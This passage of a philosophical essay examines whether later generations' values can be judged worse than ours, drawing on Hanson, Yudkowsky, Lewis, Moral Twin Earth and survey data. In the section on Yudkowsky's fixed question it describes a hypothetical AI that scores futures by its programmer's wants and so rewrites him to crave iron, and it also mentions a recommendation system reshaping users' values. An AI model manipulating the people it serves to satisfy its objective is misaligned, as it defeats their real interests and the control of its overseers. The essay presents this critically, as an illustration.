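The model also shows why preferences before and after aren't enough to judge an influence. A boy might hate his first piano lesson and love all the others. His scores could match Bob's exactly, yet most of us would think better of the AI that taught him. The paper notes that a different story with the same mathematics as its own example can make the influence seem desirable. Someone who cares about process will say that the mathematics leaves out how the AI changed each of them, but it also leaves out that music is good and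 that the conspiracy theories are false. If a recommendation system got the boy to love Bach by the same tricks that it used on Bob, some people would still object, though probably fewer. If so, people who say they are judging the process are partly judging the result.

### Changes without a manipulator

The designers in Bob's case may have wanted only satisfied users, and perhaps nobody wanted him to believe in conspiracies. Addiction often involves no manipulator either. And a music teacher who does nothing wrong may fully intend to change what her student loves. We could define a manipulator as someone who changes a person's values by bypassing her judgement. The teacher is then not a manipulator, but only because this definition brings back the test of reasons. The manipulator test fits best where one group plans the values of another, as C. S. Lewis feared that future "conditioners"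 would.

Whole societies can acquire a value that nobody planned for them. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, the index came with a lengthy report and clear warnings that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. The Descendants' values look similar. Output and copies are easy to count, and a society of minds might have started counting output as a rough sign that they were doing something worthwhile, then forgotten why they were counting it.

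### When nobody changes his mind

Every test is hard to apply to replacement, because the tests were meant for a person who changes. The mothers who prized strict obedience in Middletown in 1924 were not the same women who prized independence there in 1978, so the figures don't show how many people changed their minds. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asks whether cultural change in general comes from conversion or replacement, and suspects it comes from both.

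Small children get their first values from their parents without consenting or weighing reasons. If we applied the tests to the way the young got their values, every upbringing would count as corrupting, including the one that made the Ancestors pious.

Ammann's own proposal handles this better. She looks at how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. The student can drop the class, but the boy can't leave the organisation, and the addict becomes less able to stop as he goes on. The convert's case depends on whether she could skip church for a month without losing all her friends. A girl who grows up pious can still pass this test if she is later free to read other books and leave. Ammann doesn't think self-determination settles every case. If a recommendation system slowly makes someone obsessed with jazz, Ammann puts that case somewhere in the middle.

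We can ask the same question about a society. The disappearance of piety is less troubling if young people had religious books to read and believers to talk to, and didn't want to become pious. It is more troubling if schools had stopped mentioning piety. Still, a pious grandmother could fairly say that nobody ever answered her arguments, and that her view disappeared because the people who held it died.

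### Whether our own values would pass

Hanson's doubt that reason did much to shape past values is a powerful objection to all of this. If he is right, a strict test of process has an unwelcome result:

1. A value change is acceptable only if it was mainly a response to reasons.
2. The changes that produced our values were not mainly responses to reasons.
3. So those changes were not acceptable, and we can't hold up our values as the legitimate ones that the Descendants corrupted.

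On Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that people who feel partial to humans tend to think human values change more in response to arguments and new conditions than through "relatively random and impersonal social forces". Some admit that this was less true in the past but expect it to be truer in the future, though Hanson sees no sign of that.

Readers of the blog report that he also says the arguments for many new values were known long before the values caught on. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop, attacked slaveholding in the fourth century, for example, but it continued for another fifteen hundred years. One reader on Overcoming Bias answers that people often aren't in a position to act on a good argument until circumstances change. He guesses that the nineteenth century would have looked completely different if Eli Whitney had invented a cotton harvester in the same decade as the cotton gin.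 Another reader there argues that if the injustice of slavery explained its abolition, it should also have prevented people from setting it up. He says slavery ended because steam power could do more work than slaves.

On the charitable account, reasons still play a role, because the machine only removed an obstacle to a conclusion that was already sound. But the Descendants could give the same account of their own values. They might say that the case for output was always good, and that people clung to friendship because they were too weak to survive alone.

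*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses similar arguments about biology, which use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge our grounds for trusting them. The objection about culture is more pressing for the middle position, because its defenders have already agreed that a bad origin can discredit a value.

G. A. Cohen examines this kind of worry in "Paradoxes of Conviction", the first chapter of *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). Cohen had studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between sentences that are true because of what words mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected it. He didn't think this was an accident, but having studied at Oxford is no reason to accept the distinction. He also imagines twins raised apart, one as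 a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each sees that she would have had the other's faith if she had grown up in the other's home.

Cohen doesn't think the influence of upbringing is enough to make a belief irrational. The problem arises when one twin realizes that her reasons are no better than her sister's. It then seems irrational for her to keep believing, but Cohen is reluctant to say that so many people are irrational in their deepest convictions.

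One reply to Hanson is that the poor origin of our values should make us less confident in them without reversing our judgement. Learning that your thermometer is faulty removes your reason for thinking that it is twenty degrees, but doesn't give you a reason to think that it is freezing. Similarly, if we would have prized obedience had we grown up in 1700, that weakens our case for autonomy without showing that obedience is better. It doesn't favour output either, since the Descendants' values may have just as poor a history. But if the thermometer was your only evidence, you should now have no opinion about the temperature. Likewise, if upbringing is our only reason for valuing friendship, we should have no opinion about its value, and so can't call its loss a corruption. The reply therefore helps only if something other than upbringing supports our values.

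Loving a thing may also be different from believing something about it. A man who met his wife because he missed a train doesn't think the accident gives him less reason to love her. Perhaps we can be attached to friendship in the same way, without worrying about how we became attached to it. But then the Descendants don't need to worry about how they became attached to output either.

The other reply is that scrutiny can justify a value whatever first led people to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a very poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists tested the idea and confirmed it. Similarly, perhaps people came to oppose slavery partly because of steam engines, but can now see that they were right because they have listened to what enslaved people said about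 their lives and found no defence of slavery that can answer it.

But we can't test values by experiment, and the habits of thought we use to examine them come from the same upbringing as the values themselves. Two people who reason honestly from the same starting point can also reach opposite principles because they met the arguments in a different order. A reader on Overcoming Bias describes first being asked whether he would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. He said he would, and then felt bound by consistency to say that he would also push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. He thinks that if he had heard about the bridge first, he would have refused to push the man and then refused to pull the lever.

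Scrutiny still has some value. The trolley reader could reread the cases in the other order and trust only the conclusions that stay the same. Opposition to slavery does well on this kind of check, because people have reached it from many religions and political traditions, and former slaves were among its strongest advocates. Our preference for autonomy over filial piety does less well, since thoughtful people raised with either value often continue to prefer it. So the reply supports some of our values much better than others.

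If defenders of the middle position rely on scrutiny, they have to stop requiring that values arise without blind drift. They can still ask whether people are able to hear objections to their values and act on them. By that standard, we would have no special complaint about the Descendants' past if they had drifted into loving output as blindly as we drifted into loving autonomy. We would have a complaint if their makers had built them so that no argument for friendship could move them.

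## Does "better values" just mean better by our standards?

If a company built the Descendants so that no argument for friendship could move them, we would say their values were worse than ours, and they would say their values were better. It isn't obvious what either side is claiming. If "better" only means "better by the speaker's standards", we are saying little more than that the Descendants' values differ from ours, which they already know.

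If moral truths exist independently of anyone's standards, we can ask which generation has come closest to them. If there are no such truths, we need another way to explain how a whole society, including our own, could be wrong about what is good. One explanation borrows an idea from the philosophy of language.

### Words that keep their reference

The philosopher Saul Kripke coined the term "rigid designator" for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the example of "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as seen in the evening. The phrase "the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the Moon" also picks out Venus, but only because of how things happen to be. If cosmic dust had hidden Venus, the phrase might have picked out Mars, and on a night when a comet outshines Venus, it picks out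 the comet. "Hesperus" refers to Venus in both cases.

Kripke thought that "water" also works like a name. We first identify water as the clear liquid that fills rivers and quenches thirst, and chemists then discover that it is H₂O. Imagine a planet where a different chemical fills the rivers and quenches thirst, and people call it "water". On Kripke's account, that chemical is not water. It doesn't matter how the inhabitants use the word, because we are describing their planet in our language. Similarly, if everyone agreed tomorrow to call sand "water", sand would not become water.

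"Right" could refer to whatever meets people's standards at the time, as "the brightest object" refers to whatever happens to be brightest. In that case, if everyone came to approve of slavery, slavery would become right. Or "right" could refer to whatever meets our actual standards. Then, if everyone came to approve of slavery, they would call it "right", but it would still be wrong.

The second, rigid reading fits how most people talk. Thompson (2020), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, says that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it, just as a murderer can't make his act moral by believing that it is. He adds that theories that make moral properties independent of minds face familiar problems, such as explaining how we could know about those properties. The rigid reading seems to avoid both difficulties because human standards determine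 what "right" refers to, but what is right doesn't change when those standards do.

On this reading, someone who says "friendship is good" is talking about friendship, not about our approval of it. The habits of English speakers explain why "water" refers to H₂O, but a chemist who studies water isn't studying English speakers. Similarly, our standards may explain why "good" refers to things like friendship, even though the word doesn't refer to our standards.

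### Yudkowsky's fixed question

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a view of this kind in a series of posts in 2008. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he answers the philosopher Toby Ord, who had asked whether "I should do X" means, on Yudkowsky's view, that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky says no, and argues roughly as follows.

1. Imagine an AI whose designers want it to do whatever the programmer wants. It scores a future by how much there is of the thing the programmer wants, and the score counts double if he wants it strongly. Twenty units of something he weakly wants score 20, and thirty units of something he strongly wants score 60.
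2. The thing he weakly wants is hard to get, while iron atoms are plentiful. So the AI changes the programmer into someone who craves iron, and gives him a lot of it.
3. We would consider this a disaster, although the programmer now has exactly what he wants. So when we judge a future, we aren't only asking whether its people get what they want.
4. What we call "right" is therefore the answer to some more definite question, which stays the same when people's wants change.

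Yudkowsky compares two calculators. One works out 2 + 3 and should show 5. The other works out "What does this calculator show?", so any answer it shows is correct, which makes it useless. He thinks we resemble the first, and that our question is something like how to keep our friends and our people from harm, how everyone could have more fun, and about a thousand other things.

We can answer such a question wrongly, and we can also be wrong about what the question is. Yudkowsky says that a calculator of the first kind might have no access to its own transistors, so it could not print out the question it is answering. We are in a similar position, which is why a moral argument can surprise us.

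His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* shows how a whole society can make the first kind of mistake. The Pebblesorters care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles, but can't say what makes a heap correct. Three thousand years ago their leader Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built more. Over the centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to doubt him, and eventually they scattered every heap of 91. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

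The reader can see that the Pebblesorters want heaps with a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters can't. 91 is 7 × 13, and 1,957 is 19 × 103, so Biko's heap was incorrect even when everyone admired it. The Pebblesorters discovered this through argument and a growing sense that something was wrong, without ever learning what a prime number is.

Some Pebblesorter philosophers, the Heap Relativists, say that opinions about heaps have only changed at random, and that progress seems real because people in each age condemn the ages that differ from their own. They are wrong about the Pebblesorters, whose changing opinions came closer to picking out the prime numbers. But the mistake is easy to make, since a people whose opinions had changed at random would feel just as sure that they had improved.

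The parable is easier than our own case because being prime is a simple property. Suppose Biko's followers had never given up 91. They might have been trying to build prime heaps and making a mistake, or they might have wanted heaps that were either prime or 91, and their verdicts would fit both descriptions. We could learn more by watching how they reacted when someone laid out the 91 pebbles in seven rows of thirteen, because people who wanted primes would presumably be troubled. Yudkowsky therefore counts a person's responses to arguments as part of what she is asking. But our values may follow no simple pattern, and our responses may not settle every case.

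Ord pressed Yudkowsky on this in the comments. He imagined Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure but would come to care about everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, so what Mary should do probably depends on what she would come to care about. This is closer to Ord's original summary than Yudkowsky's rejection of it suggests. His remaining objection is that the process has to start from Mary as she is. If someone drugged her until she loved iron, he would say that she had been harmed, and that something other than "should" now directed her actions.

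Someone still has to decide which influences count as arguments. Yudkowsky accepted learning a fact as a legitimate way to change our values and rejected taking a drug, but admitted that these were themselves moral judgments. He also allowed that we might reach different values if we heard the same arguments in a different order, so there may be no single set of values we would come to hold.

Ord also asks whether two good changes can make a bad one. Suppose a person's present values approve of a change, and her new values approve of a second change, but her original values would have rejected the final result. Yudkowsky seems to be answering this when he writes "That's progress" and adds that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization. If so, his fixed question allows a long series of small, well-argued steps to end somewhere we would hate. Such a series could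 lead from us to the Descendants, and then he could not call them corrupt just because they appal us.

In *No License To Be Human*, a post from the same month, Yudkowsky warns against a different misreading, that we may act on an impulse just because it is human. A woman who pulls a child off a railway line does it because the child would otherwise die, not because humans tend to approve of it. If evolution had made us indifferent to children, saving them would still be right.

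### Three generations score three worlds

Suppose the Ancestors, we and the Descendants each rate all three worlds out of 10. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that each generation largely lives up to its own values.

| Who is judging | The Ancestors' world | Our world | The Descendants' world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ancestors | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| We | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| The Descendants | 2 | 5 | 9 |

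The Ancestors criticize us for disobedience but give us some credit for looking after our families. We dislike the Ancestors' forced marriages and the Descendants' friendless lives. The Descendants think poorly of both the Ancestors and us, though they value how much we produce.

In every row, the judge's own world scores highest. In our row, the scores rise from 3 to 8 and then drop to 2. The Ancestors see a decline that starts right after them, and the Descendants see a steady rise up to their own time. If the Descendants had successors whose values seemed strange to them, they would probably expect a decline after themselves too.

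The fact that history seems to have moved toward our values isn't much evidence of progress. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that several centuries of movement toward liberal values may reflect moral truth. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals*, one character replies that someone writing in 1750 could have looked back over three centuries of conquest and concluded that history tends toward colonialism.

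The pattern isn't inevitable. The Greek poet Hesiod described a decline from a golden age to his own age of iron, and wished he had been born at another time, because he believed people had stopped living up to standards he still held. Nor does the pattern show that progress is an illusion. If the Pebblesorters of every century had filled in such a table, Biko's followers would have rated themselves highest, and the later Pebblesorters would still have been right to reject heaps of 91.

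We also give our own world 8, so we can imagine a world that we would rate more highly, perhaps one like ours with less cruelty and loneliness. By our standards, people kinder than we are would have better values than we do, so "better values" doesn't have to mean "values more like ours".

We could instead ask how each world scores with its own inhabitants by reading down the table's diagonal. The scores there are 9, 8 and 9, so the three worlds look about equally good, with the Descendants slightly ahead of us. This can make it seem that we have nothing to complain about.

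But a row shows how one judge rates three worlds, while on the diagonal the judge changes with the world, so the scores there measure how pleased each people is with its own way of life. The AI that turned its programmer into a lover of iron was in effect trying to raise the diagonal score. It could reach 10 in any world, however empty, by making the inhabitants adore that world.

The scores on the diagonal may not even be comparable. If one shopper says her lunch cost 900 and another says his cost 8, we can't tell who paid more until we know that she paid in yen and he paid in pounds. The Ancestors' 9 and the Descendants' 9 come from judges who count different things, and nobody has given a way to convert between their scores.

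Most of us do care how pleased people are with their lives, which is partly why we gave the Descendants' world a 2 and not a 0. But their contentment then counts within our row, as one of the things we value, alongside friendship and freedom.

The Ancestors could therefore condemn us, even after learning all the facts, without our being wrong. Their 4 is a rating of our world by their standards. When we say that our world is better than theirs, the reference of "better" depends on our standards, and what we say can be true. We can also call the Descendants' world worse than ours without contradicting ourselves, since both judgments come from the same row. So the fact that the Ancestors would have been horrified by our world is not enough to discredit our horror at the Descendants' world.

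We might still have reason to listen to the Ancestors. If they marked us down for leaving our parents to die alone, they may have noticed something that matters by our standards too. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* said that he wouldn't take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. Another reader asked whether the commenter, if he had been born in 1800 and travelled to the present, would on the same grounds have refused to listen to arguments against slavery. Even if "right" has a fixed reference, other people may know more than we do about what it refers to.

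### Lewis's doubt

The philosopher David Lewis held that values depend on what we are like. His *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) proposed that the values are exactly those things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, conditions are ideal, roughly, when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. On this theory we can be wrong about what is valuable, because we may not have imagined it well.

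The theory seems to imply that if we had been disposed to value different things, those things would have been values. Lewis says this doesn't quite follow, but that the theory "comes too close for comfort". The obvious remedy is to make the definition rigid, so that values are what we are actually disposed to value. Then cruelty would not have been a value even if people had loved it.

Lewis thought that this makes the worry harder to state without making it go away. If we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, we would still have used "value" in the same way, for whatever our actual dispositions favoured. We would have called seasickness and petty sleaze values, and in our language that would have been true. So someone troubled that our values depend on an accident of our nature has no reason to feel relieved.

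This seems right, and it damages the hope that a point about words could give our standards an authority they otherwise lack. It does less damage to the practical stance. Gandhi refuses the murder pill because people would die, and he doesn't need a theory of the word "wrong" to do so. Similarly, we can want friendship to survive while accepting that creatures with a different history would want something else. But Lewis's argument should worry us if we want friendship to survive only because we believe our standards are no accident.

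Lewis's definition also raises the question of who "we" are. Egan (2012) argues in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* that the theory has a problem if people's dispositions don't converge. Either nothing is a value, because nothing draws the right response from everyone, or what counts as a value differs from person to person. In the table, if "we" includes all three generations, perhaps none of piety, friendship and output is a value. If it includes only the people alive today, we have a definite standard, but the Ancestors and the Descendants each have one too.

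Michael Smith (1989) tried to avoid this by tying rightness to what all rational creatures would desire if they reasoned well. One of his candidate principles is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, you have some reason to do so. If that principle is valid, a person who believes she can relieve someone's pain but sees no reason to violates a norm of reason, much as someone does who wants an end but sees no reason to take the means. The Descendants would then be mistaken if they ignored suffering, whatever their history, and we wouldn't need to fix the reference of any word to say so.

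Lewis thought that calling such a requirement "rational necessity" was just playing with words. Smith replied that we can at least say what form the requirement would take, but admitted that there might be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, he says, moral judgments are strictly false unless we revise our idea of rightness. A principle about pain may also do little to support the value of friendship, because the Descendants need not be in any pain.

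### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked the comparison between "right" and "water" in papers from the early 1990s. They started from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Suppose an Earthling visits, points to a glass of XYZ and says "That isn't water", and his host says it is. Once they know the chemistry, they can see that they don't disagree, because "water" refers to H₂O in his language and to XYZ in his host's.

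On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do. They praise and blame with these words, teach them to their children and usually try to do what they call right. But they apply the words by different standards. Suppose that our use of them ultimately depends on the consequences of actions, while theirs depends on strict rules, perhaps because they feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise to save a stranger, and a Twin Earthling says it is wrong.

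If "right" worked like "water", they would again be talking past each other, and each would be saying something true in his own language. Horgan and Timmons think we would clearly say instead that the two disagree about what is right, and that learning about each other's psychology wouldn't end the argument. Holland (2001), in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, takes up the same challenge for theories like Lewis's.

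The objection also applies to the table. When an Ancestor says "It is wrong to defy your father" and we say that it isn't, the rigid account seems to make both statements true, since each refers to the speaker's own standards. The Ancestor's condemnation would then be compatible with our being right, but only because the two statements would be about different things. Many Ancestors would think that they were contradicting us.

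Yudkowsky thinks that we share a "frame of moral reference" with the ancient Greeks, but not with a machine that only wants paperclips. On this view, the Ancestors and we are giving different answers to the same question, like the countries that fought over 1,957 pebbles, so at least one side is mistaken. The table then records opinions, and a whole generation can be wrong about the question it is asking.

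This answer is harder to apply to the Descendants. If their minds grew out of ours through arguments that we could follow, they may still be asking what is right, as we are. If somebody trained them from the start to love output, they may be asking a different question. On Yudkowsky's view, they would then be doing something other than disagreeing with us about what is right. That sounds plausible for a paperclip maximizer, but less so for minds that can explain their way of life to us and ask what we find wrong with it.

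Moral Twin Earth is a serious problem for the claim that "better" works just like "water". The practical conflict remains whatever the words mean. Two people who have to share a car can disagree about whether to drive to the sea or the mountains, even if neither has said anything false. Expressivists think moral disagreement is of this kind. On their view, someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong is expressing an attitude, and she can take that attitude toward a world in which everybody enjoys kicking dogs. She can therefore still call it wrong in that world, which is the result that made the rigid account attractive, without holding that her opponents mean something different by "wrong".

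### The Descendants' own fixed word

The Descendants can also make their word rigid by saying that "better" refers to what their actual standards pick out. On that usage, even if everyone had gone on loving friendship, as we do, output would still have been what mattered, and we would all have been wrong. They can add that our approval of friendship doesn't make it good, just as calling sand "water" doesn't fill a lake. The Ancestors can say the same about piety.

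"Actual" works here like "here". People in Lima and Oslo can both truly say "I am here", but this doesn't show that either city is special. Similarly, every generation can truly say, in its own language, that its standards don't become wrong when later people abandon them. So an outsider can't use rigid designation to tell who is right, and it doesn't break the tie between us and the Descendants. If we could overrule them because "right" is our word, the Ancestors could have used the same argument against us.

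Despite the symmetry, it isn't a mistake to judge by our own standards. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her daughter isn't claiming that her daughter is the most important child in the world, and it doesn't matter to her that another mother would have run in for a different child. In the same way, we can act on our care for friendship without supposing that the word "good" favours us. But the symmetry does mean that we can only persuade the Descendants by talking about friendship and what they would be missing.

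However, words usually keep their reference as one generation teaches them to the next. A child who has never heard of H₂O still refers to it when she says "water", because she learned the word from people who used it to refer to H₂O. If the Descendants learned "better" from us, perhaps it still refers to what it does when we use it, and their claim that output is better than friendship is false in their own language.

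But reference can also shift without anyone intending it. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island, and others followed him. Nobody now thinks our maps are wrong because of this. If the Descendants have used "better" for output for ten thousand years, and have built their laws and praise around it, the word has probably moved too. They would no longer be making a mistake in their own language, though the loss of friendship could still be regrettable by our standards.

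## How far values have changed, and whether our ancestors would object on reflection

The scores in the table of three generations were invented, including the 4 that the Ancestors gave us after learning all the facts, and we can't ask the dead for real ones. The ancestor argument assumes that our ancestors' values were very different from ours, and that they would still have condemned our values once they understood our lives. But there is evidence that bears on both assumptions, and Carlsmith's question about Aristotle was meant to test the second.

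### Energy and hierarchy

Ian Morris, who teaches classics and history at Stanford, argues that values have changed greatly over the long run because people changed how they got their energy, first from foraging, then from farming and then from fossil fuels. Pitetti's (2017) review of his book, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, quotes its main claims. Foragers "value equality over most kinds of hierarchy and are quite tolerant of violence". Farmers, who for Morris include nearly everyone in the ten thousand years before 1800, put hierarchy above equality. Most people today think that democracy and gender equality are good and that violence and unequal wealth are bad.

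Morris explains this by selection. According to *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the Commonwealth Club's notice for one of his talks, people in forager bands did better if they valued equality but were ready to settle problems violently. Farming societies that accepted hierarchy grew more grain and fought off raiders better. Industrial societies produced more when they gave people freedom and a vote. In each case people came to see the arrangement that worked as the virtuous one.

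If Morris is right, values have changed enormously but not steadily in one direction, and on equality we are closer to the foragers than to the farmers who came after them. A forager who hated taking orders might find our politics less repellent than a medieval peasant would. Our ancestors would therefore have condemned us for different things, and some would have condemned each other more than us.

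The evidence for the oldest values is thin. Archaeologists infer what early foragers cared about from graves, houses and the habits of recent foragers, and most of the written records of farming societies come from people near the top. The historian Jonathan Spence discusses how hard it is to measure past values in a reply printed in Morris's book. Many farmers may have put up with hierarchy without valuing it. In 1381 the priest John Ball preached to English rebels on the rhyme "When Adam delved and Eve span, who was then the gentleman?" But plenty of poor people sang the hymn "All Things Bright and Beautiful", published in 1848, which has a verse in which God made the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate.

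### What the surveys show

Surveys give firmer evidence but cover only a few generations. In Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander lists rough figures for the United States between 1940 and 2020. Church membership fell from 75 to 50 percent. The share of people who had sex before marriage rose from 20 to 75 percent, and the share who had used marijuana rose from 4 to 49 percent. These figures measure behaviour, which can change while values stay the same. For example, contraception made premarital sex less risky for people who had never thought it wrong.

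Opinion polls measure attitudes more directly. *Global directions of change in moral norms* cites a comparison of 27 moral issues in the United States and Britain over about half a century. Attitudes changed in almost the same way in both countries. Acceptance of homosexuality rose quickly, acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly, and support for the death penalty fell. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares more than 900,000 ratings of how appropriate people in 26 societies find various everyday behaviours. Some ratings were collected in 2000–2003 and the rest about two decades later. The study's starting hypothesis was that liberty and care would come to matter more to people, and purity less.

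The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led it for many years, found that people in 33 of the 49 countries he examined became more religious between 1981 and 2007. From about 2007 to 2019, people in 43 of the 49 became less religious. A forecast in 2007 that extended the earlier trend would have been wrong about most of these countries.

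Hanson uses the survey to support his account of foragers and farmers. In blog posts collected as *Our Past*, he argues that people in poorer countries tend to resemble farmers and to have more respect for authority, honour and gods who punish wrongdoing. People in richer countries are more like foragers. They have fewer children, are more reluctant to discipline them, and are more accepting of divorce. He claims only that the pattern fits reasonably well. A comparison between rich and poor countries can't show that poor countries will change in the same way as they grow richer.

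We may overestimate how far values have changed. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni writes on his blog, Experimental History, that he asked people to estimate how public opinion had shifted on a range of issues. They usually overestimated the change, and sometimes they got the direction wrong.

### Where concern has narrowed

Many people summarize the history of morality as an expanding circle. The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that concern for others begins with the family, spreads to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally reaches animals. The philosopher Peter Singer took up the idea in *The Expanding Circle*. If this is right, values have changed in a particular direction, and a well-informed ancestor might see our values as an extension of his own.

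*The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that this history leaves out everything that has dropped out of the circle of moral concern. The largest group is the gods. In Herodotus, the god Pan complains to a messenger that the Athenians neglect him although he has helped them, and the Athenians build him a shrine when they hear of it. Ancient people also had duties to sacred places, graves and the ancestral house. Today, builders in Iceland may pause work on a road out of concern for elves, but they still finish it.

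The treatment of animals also has a mixed history. Medieval courts sometimes put rats and insects on trial and acquitted them, and snakes were sacred in many places. Laws now protect endangered species, but there are also factory farms. Gwern suggests that the treatment of abortion and infanticide looks more like a cycle or a random walk than progress, since societies have at various times required, permitted and banned them.

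An obvious reply is that we dropped the gods because we stopped believing in them. In a passage that Gwern quotes, C. S. Lewis made this point about witches, arguing that if we really thought some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using his powers to kill people, we would want to punish them severely. Our factual beliefs changed, and a seventeenth-century judge who came to share them would have no reason to object that we no longer punish people for witchcraft. Gwern applies the same reasoning to treason. Americans rarely execute traitors now, perhaps because no traitor could help a foreign army occupy the country.

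Learning new facts might not remove all of our ancestors' objections to our values. Gwern points out that most people still say they believe in a god but give the god's wishes far less weight than their predecessors did. In the Acts of the Apostles, Ananias and Sapphira sell some land, give the church only part of the money while secretly keeping the rest, and fall down dead. Modern Christians read the same story but still keep their savings. (Some say the couple's crime was lying, which may be right.) An early Christian who condemned modern Christians for this would share most of their beliefs about God, so new facts wouldn't easily change his mind.

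Values about family and honour have also changed. Many people in the past would have been shocked that we hardly know our second cousins but follow the marriages of actors. A gentleman who fought duels might accept that courts settle quarrels more fairly and with fewer deaths, and still despise us for relying on them to defend our good name, because he thinks that people who do so have lost their pride.

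### Would they come round?

In his argument with Hanson, Mowshowitz takes a more qualified position than his example of Apollo suggests. In Lantz's paraphrase, he allows that some people of the past, especially those with strong religious beliefs, would think our world very bad. But he expects the average ancient Greek or Egyptian to get over the shock, approve of the long lives and good houses, and on reflection endorse most of our attitudes too. He would also be mostly fine with, though not delighted by, a galaxy full of people with the values of China in 2000 BC.

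Hanson says the ancients would object to our promiscuity, self-indulgence and destruction of nature, among other things. Mowshowitz answers that most of the old rules were necessary for prosperity and social order, and he thinks people who no longer needed them could let them go. Hanson asks whether Mowshowitz wants the adaptive features or the ones he likes.

Hanson's reply to the Apollo example, that people don't see their attitudes to family or death as means to anything, matters most here. A value can have a function that its holders know nothing about. Morris may be right that respect for rank spread because it helped people to grow grain, but it doesn't follow that peasants respected their lords in order to grow grain. Mowshowitz's argument depends on the ancients having held their values as means, and evidence that the values were useful doesn't show this. We would need to know how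 people reacted when someone offered them the same benefit in another way.

The *Analects* of Confucius records such a case. Custom required a son to mourn a dead parent for three years. A disciple, Zai Wo, suggests that one year is enough, because a gentleman who neglects rites and music for three years will lose his skill in them. Instead of answering this argument, Confucius asks whether Zai Wo would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing fine clothes after only a year. When Zai Wo says yes, Confucius tells him to go ahead, but after he leaves calls him unfeeling, since a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. The case strongly favours Hanson, because a thoughtful man heard a practical argument for relaxing filial piety and thought worse of the person who made it.

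The story of Pan supports Mowshowitz. Pan complains that he did the Athenians favours and got nothing back, and they respond as if settling a debt. If they had learned that Pan did not exist and the favours were luck, they would presumably have thought they owed nothing. But some worshippers surely loved their gods as well as bargaining with them, and would have grieved to learn that the gods did not exist.

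Slavery is Mowshowitz's main example, and it is a harder case than it looks. John Newton is a real ancestor who changed his mind. He captained slave ships in the 1750s, before he wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", and said that he had no scruples about the trade at the time. By 1788, when he published a pamphlet condemning it, he had heard arguments and knew the facts better than almost any reader in England.

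Other defenders of slavery seem to have valued it for the rank it gave white people rather than for its usefulness. In December 1860, William Harris, whom Mississippi had sent to persuade Georgia to leave the Union, said his state would rather see its white people burn on a single funeral pyre than live as the equals of black people. John Townsend, a South Carolina planter, wrote in a pamphlet that year that a white skin was a title of nobility even for a man who owned no slaves. When slavery ended, the Southern states preserved that rank through segregation. These men held false beliefs about race, and some might have changed their minds if they had lost those beliefs. But to the extent that they wanted to be above someone, labour-saving machines would not have given them what they wanted.

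Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also talked with Hanson, brought up a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the present and quickly accepts that women are men's intellectual equals. Aaronson found the speed implausible, but thought that after a decade here Plato might find our world ordinary. Plato already let women rule in the *Republic*, so his low opinion of democracy is a better test of whether he would adopt our values. He had spent most of his life in a democracy, and it had executed his teacher, so more facts about voting might not have changed his mind. Hanson commented that Plato might come to agree with us because he is human, while minds very different from ours might not.

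Whether our ancestors would object on reflection depends roughly on what changed. Many would probably come to approve where we have stopped hurting people because we no longer believe in witches or natural slaves. But many would probably still object that we give less weight to things they loved, such as a parent's memory or a family's name. Hanson's argument depends on lasting condemnation of this second kind, but that is also where we find it hardest to show that our values are an improvement. The objections of a well-informed Confucius are therefore a poor example of a past mistake, and a reason to wonder whether he has noticed something we have missed.

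### The feeling that people are getting worse

People have complained about moral decline for at least two thousand years. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) ask whether these complaints are ever accurate. They first collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most people said that morality had declined, and that answer was no more common in later years than in earlier ones. The results were similar in 59 other countries, where 354,120 people answered 58 questions between 1996 and 2007.

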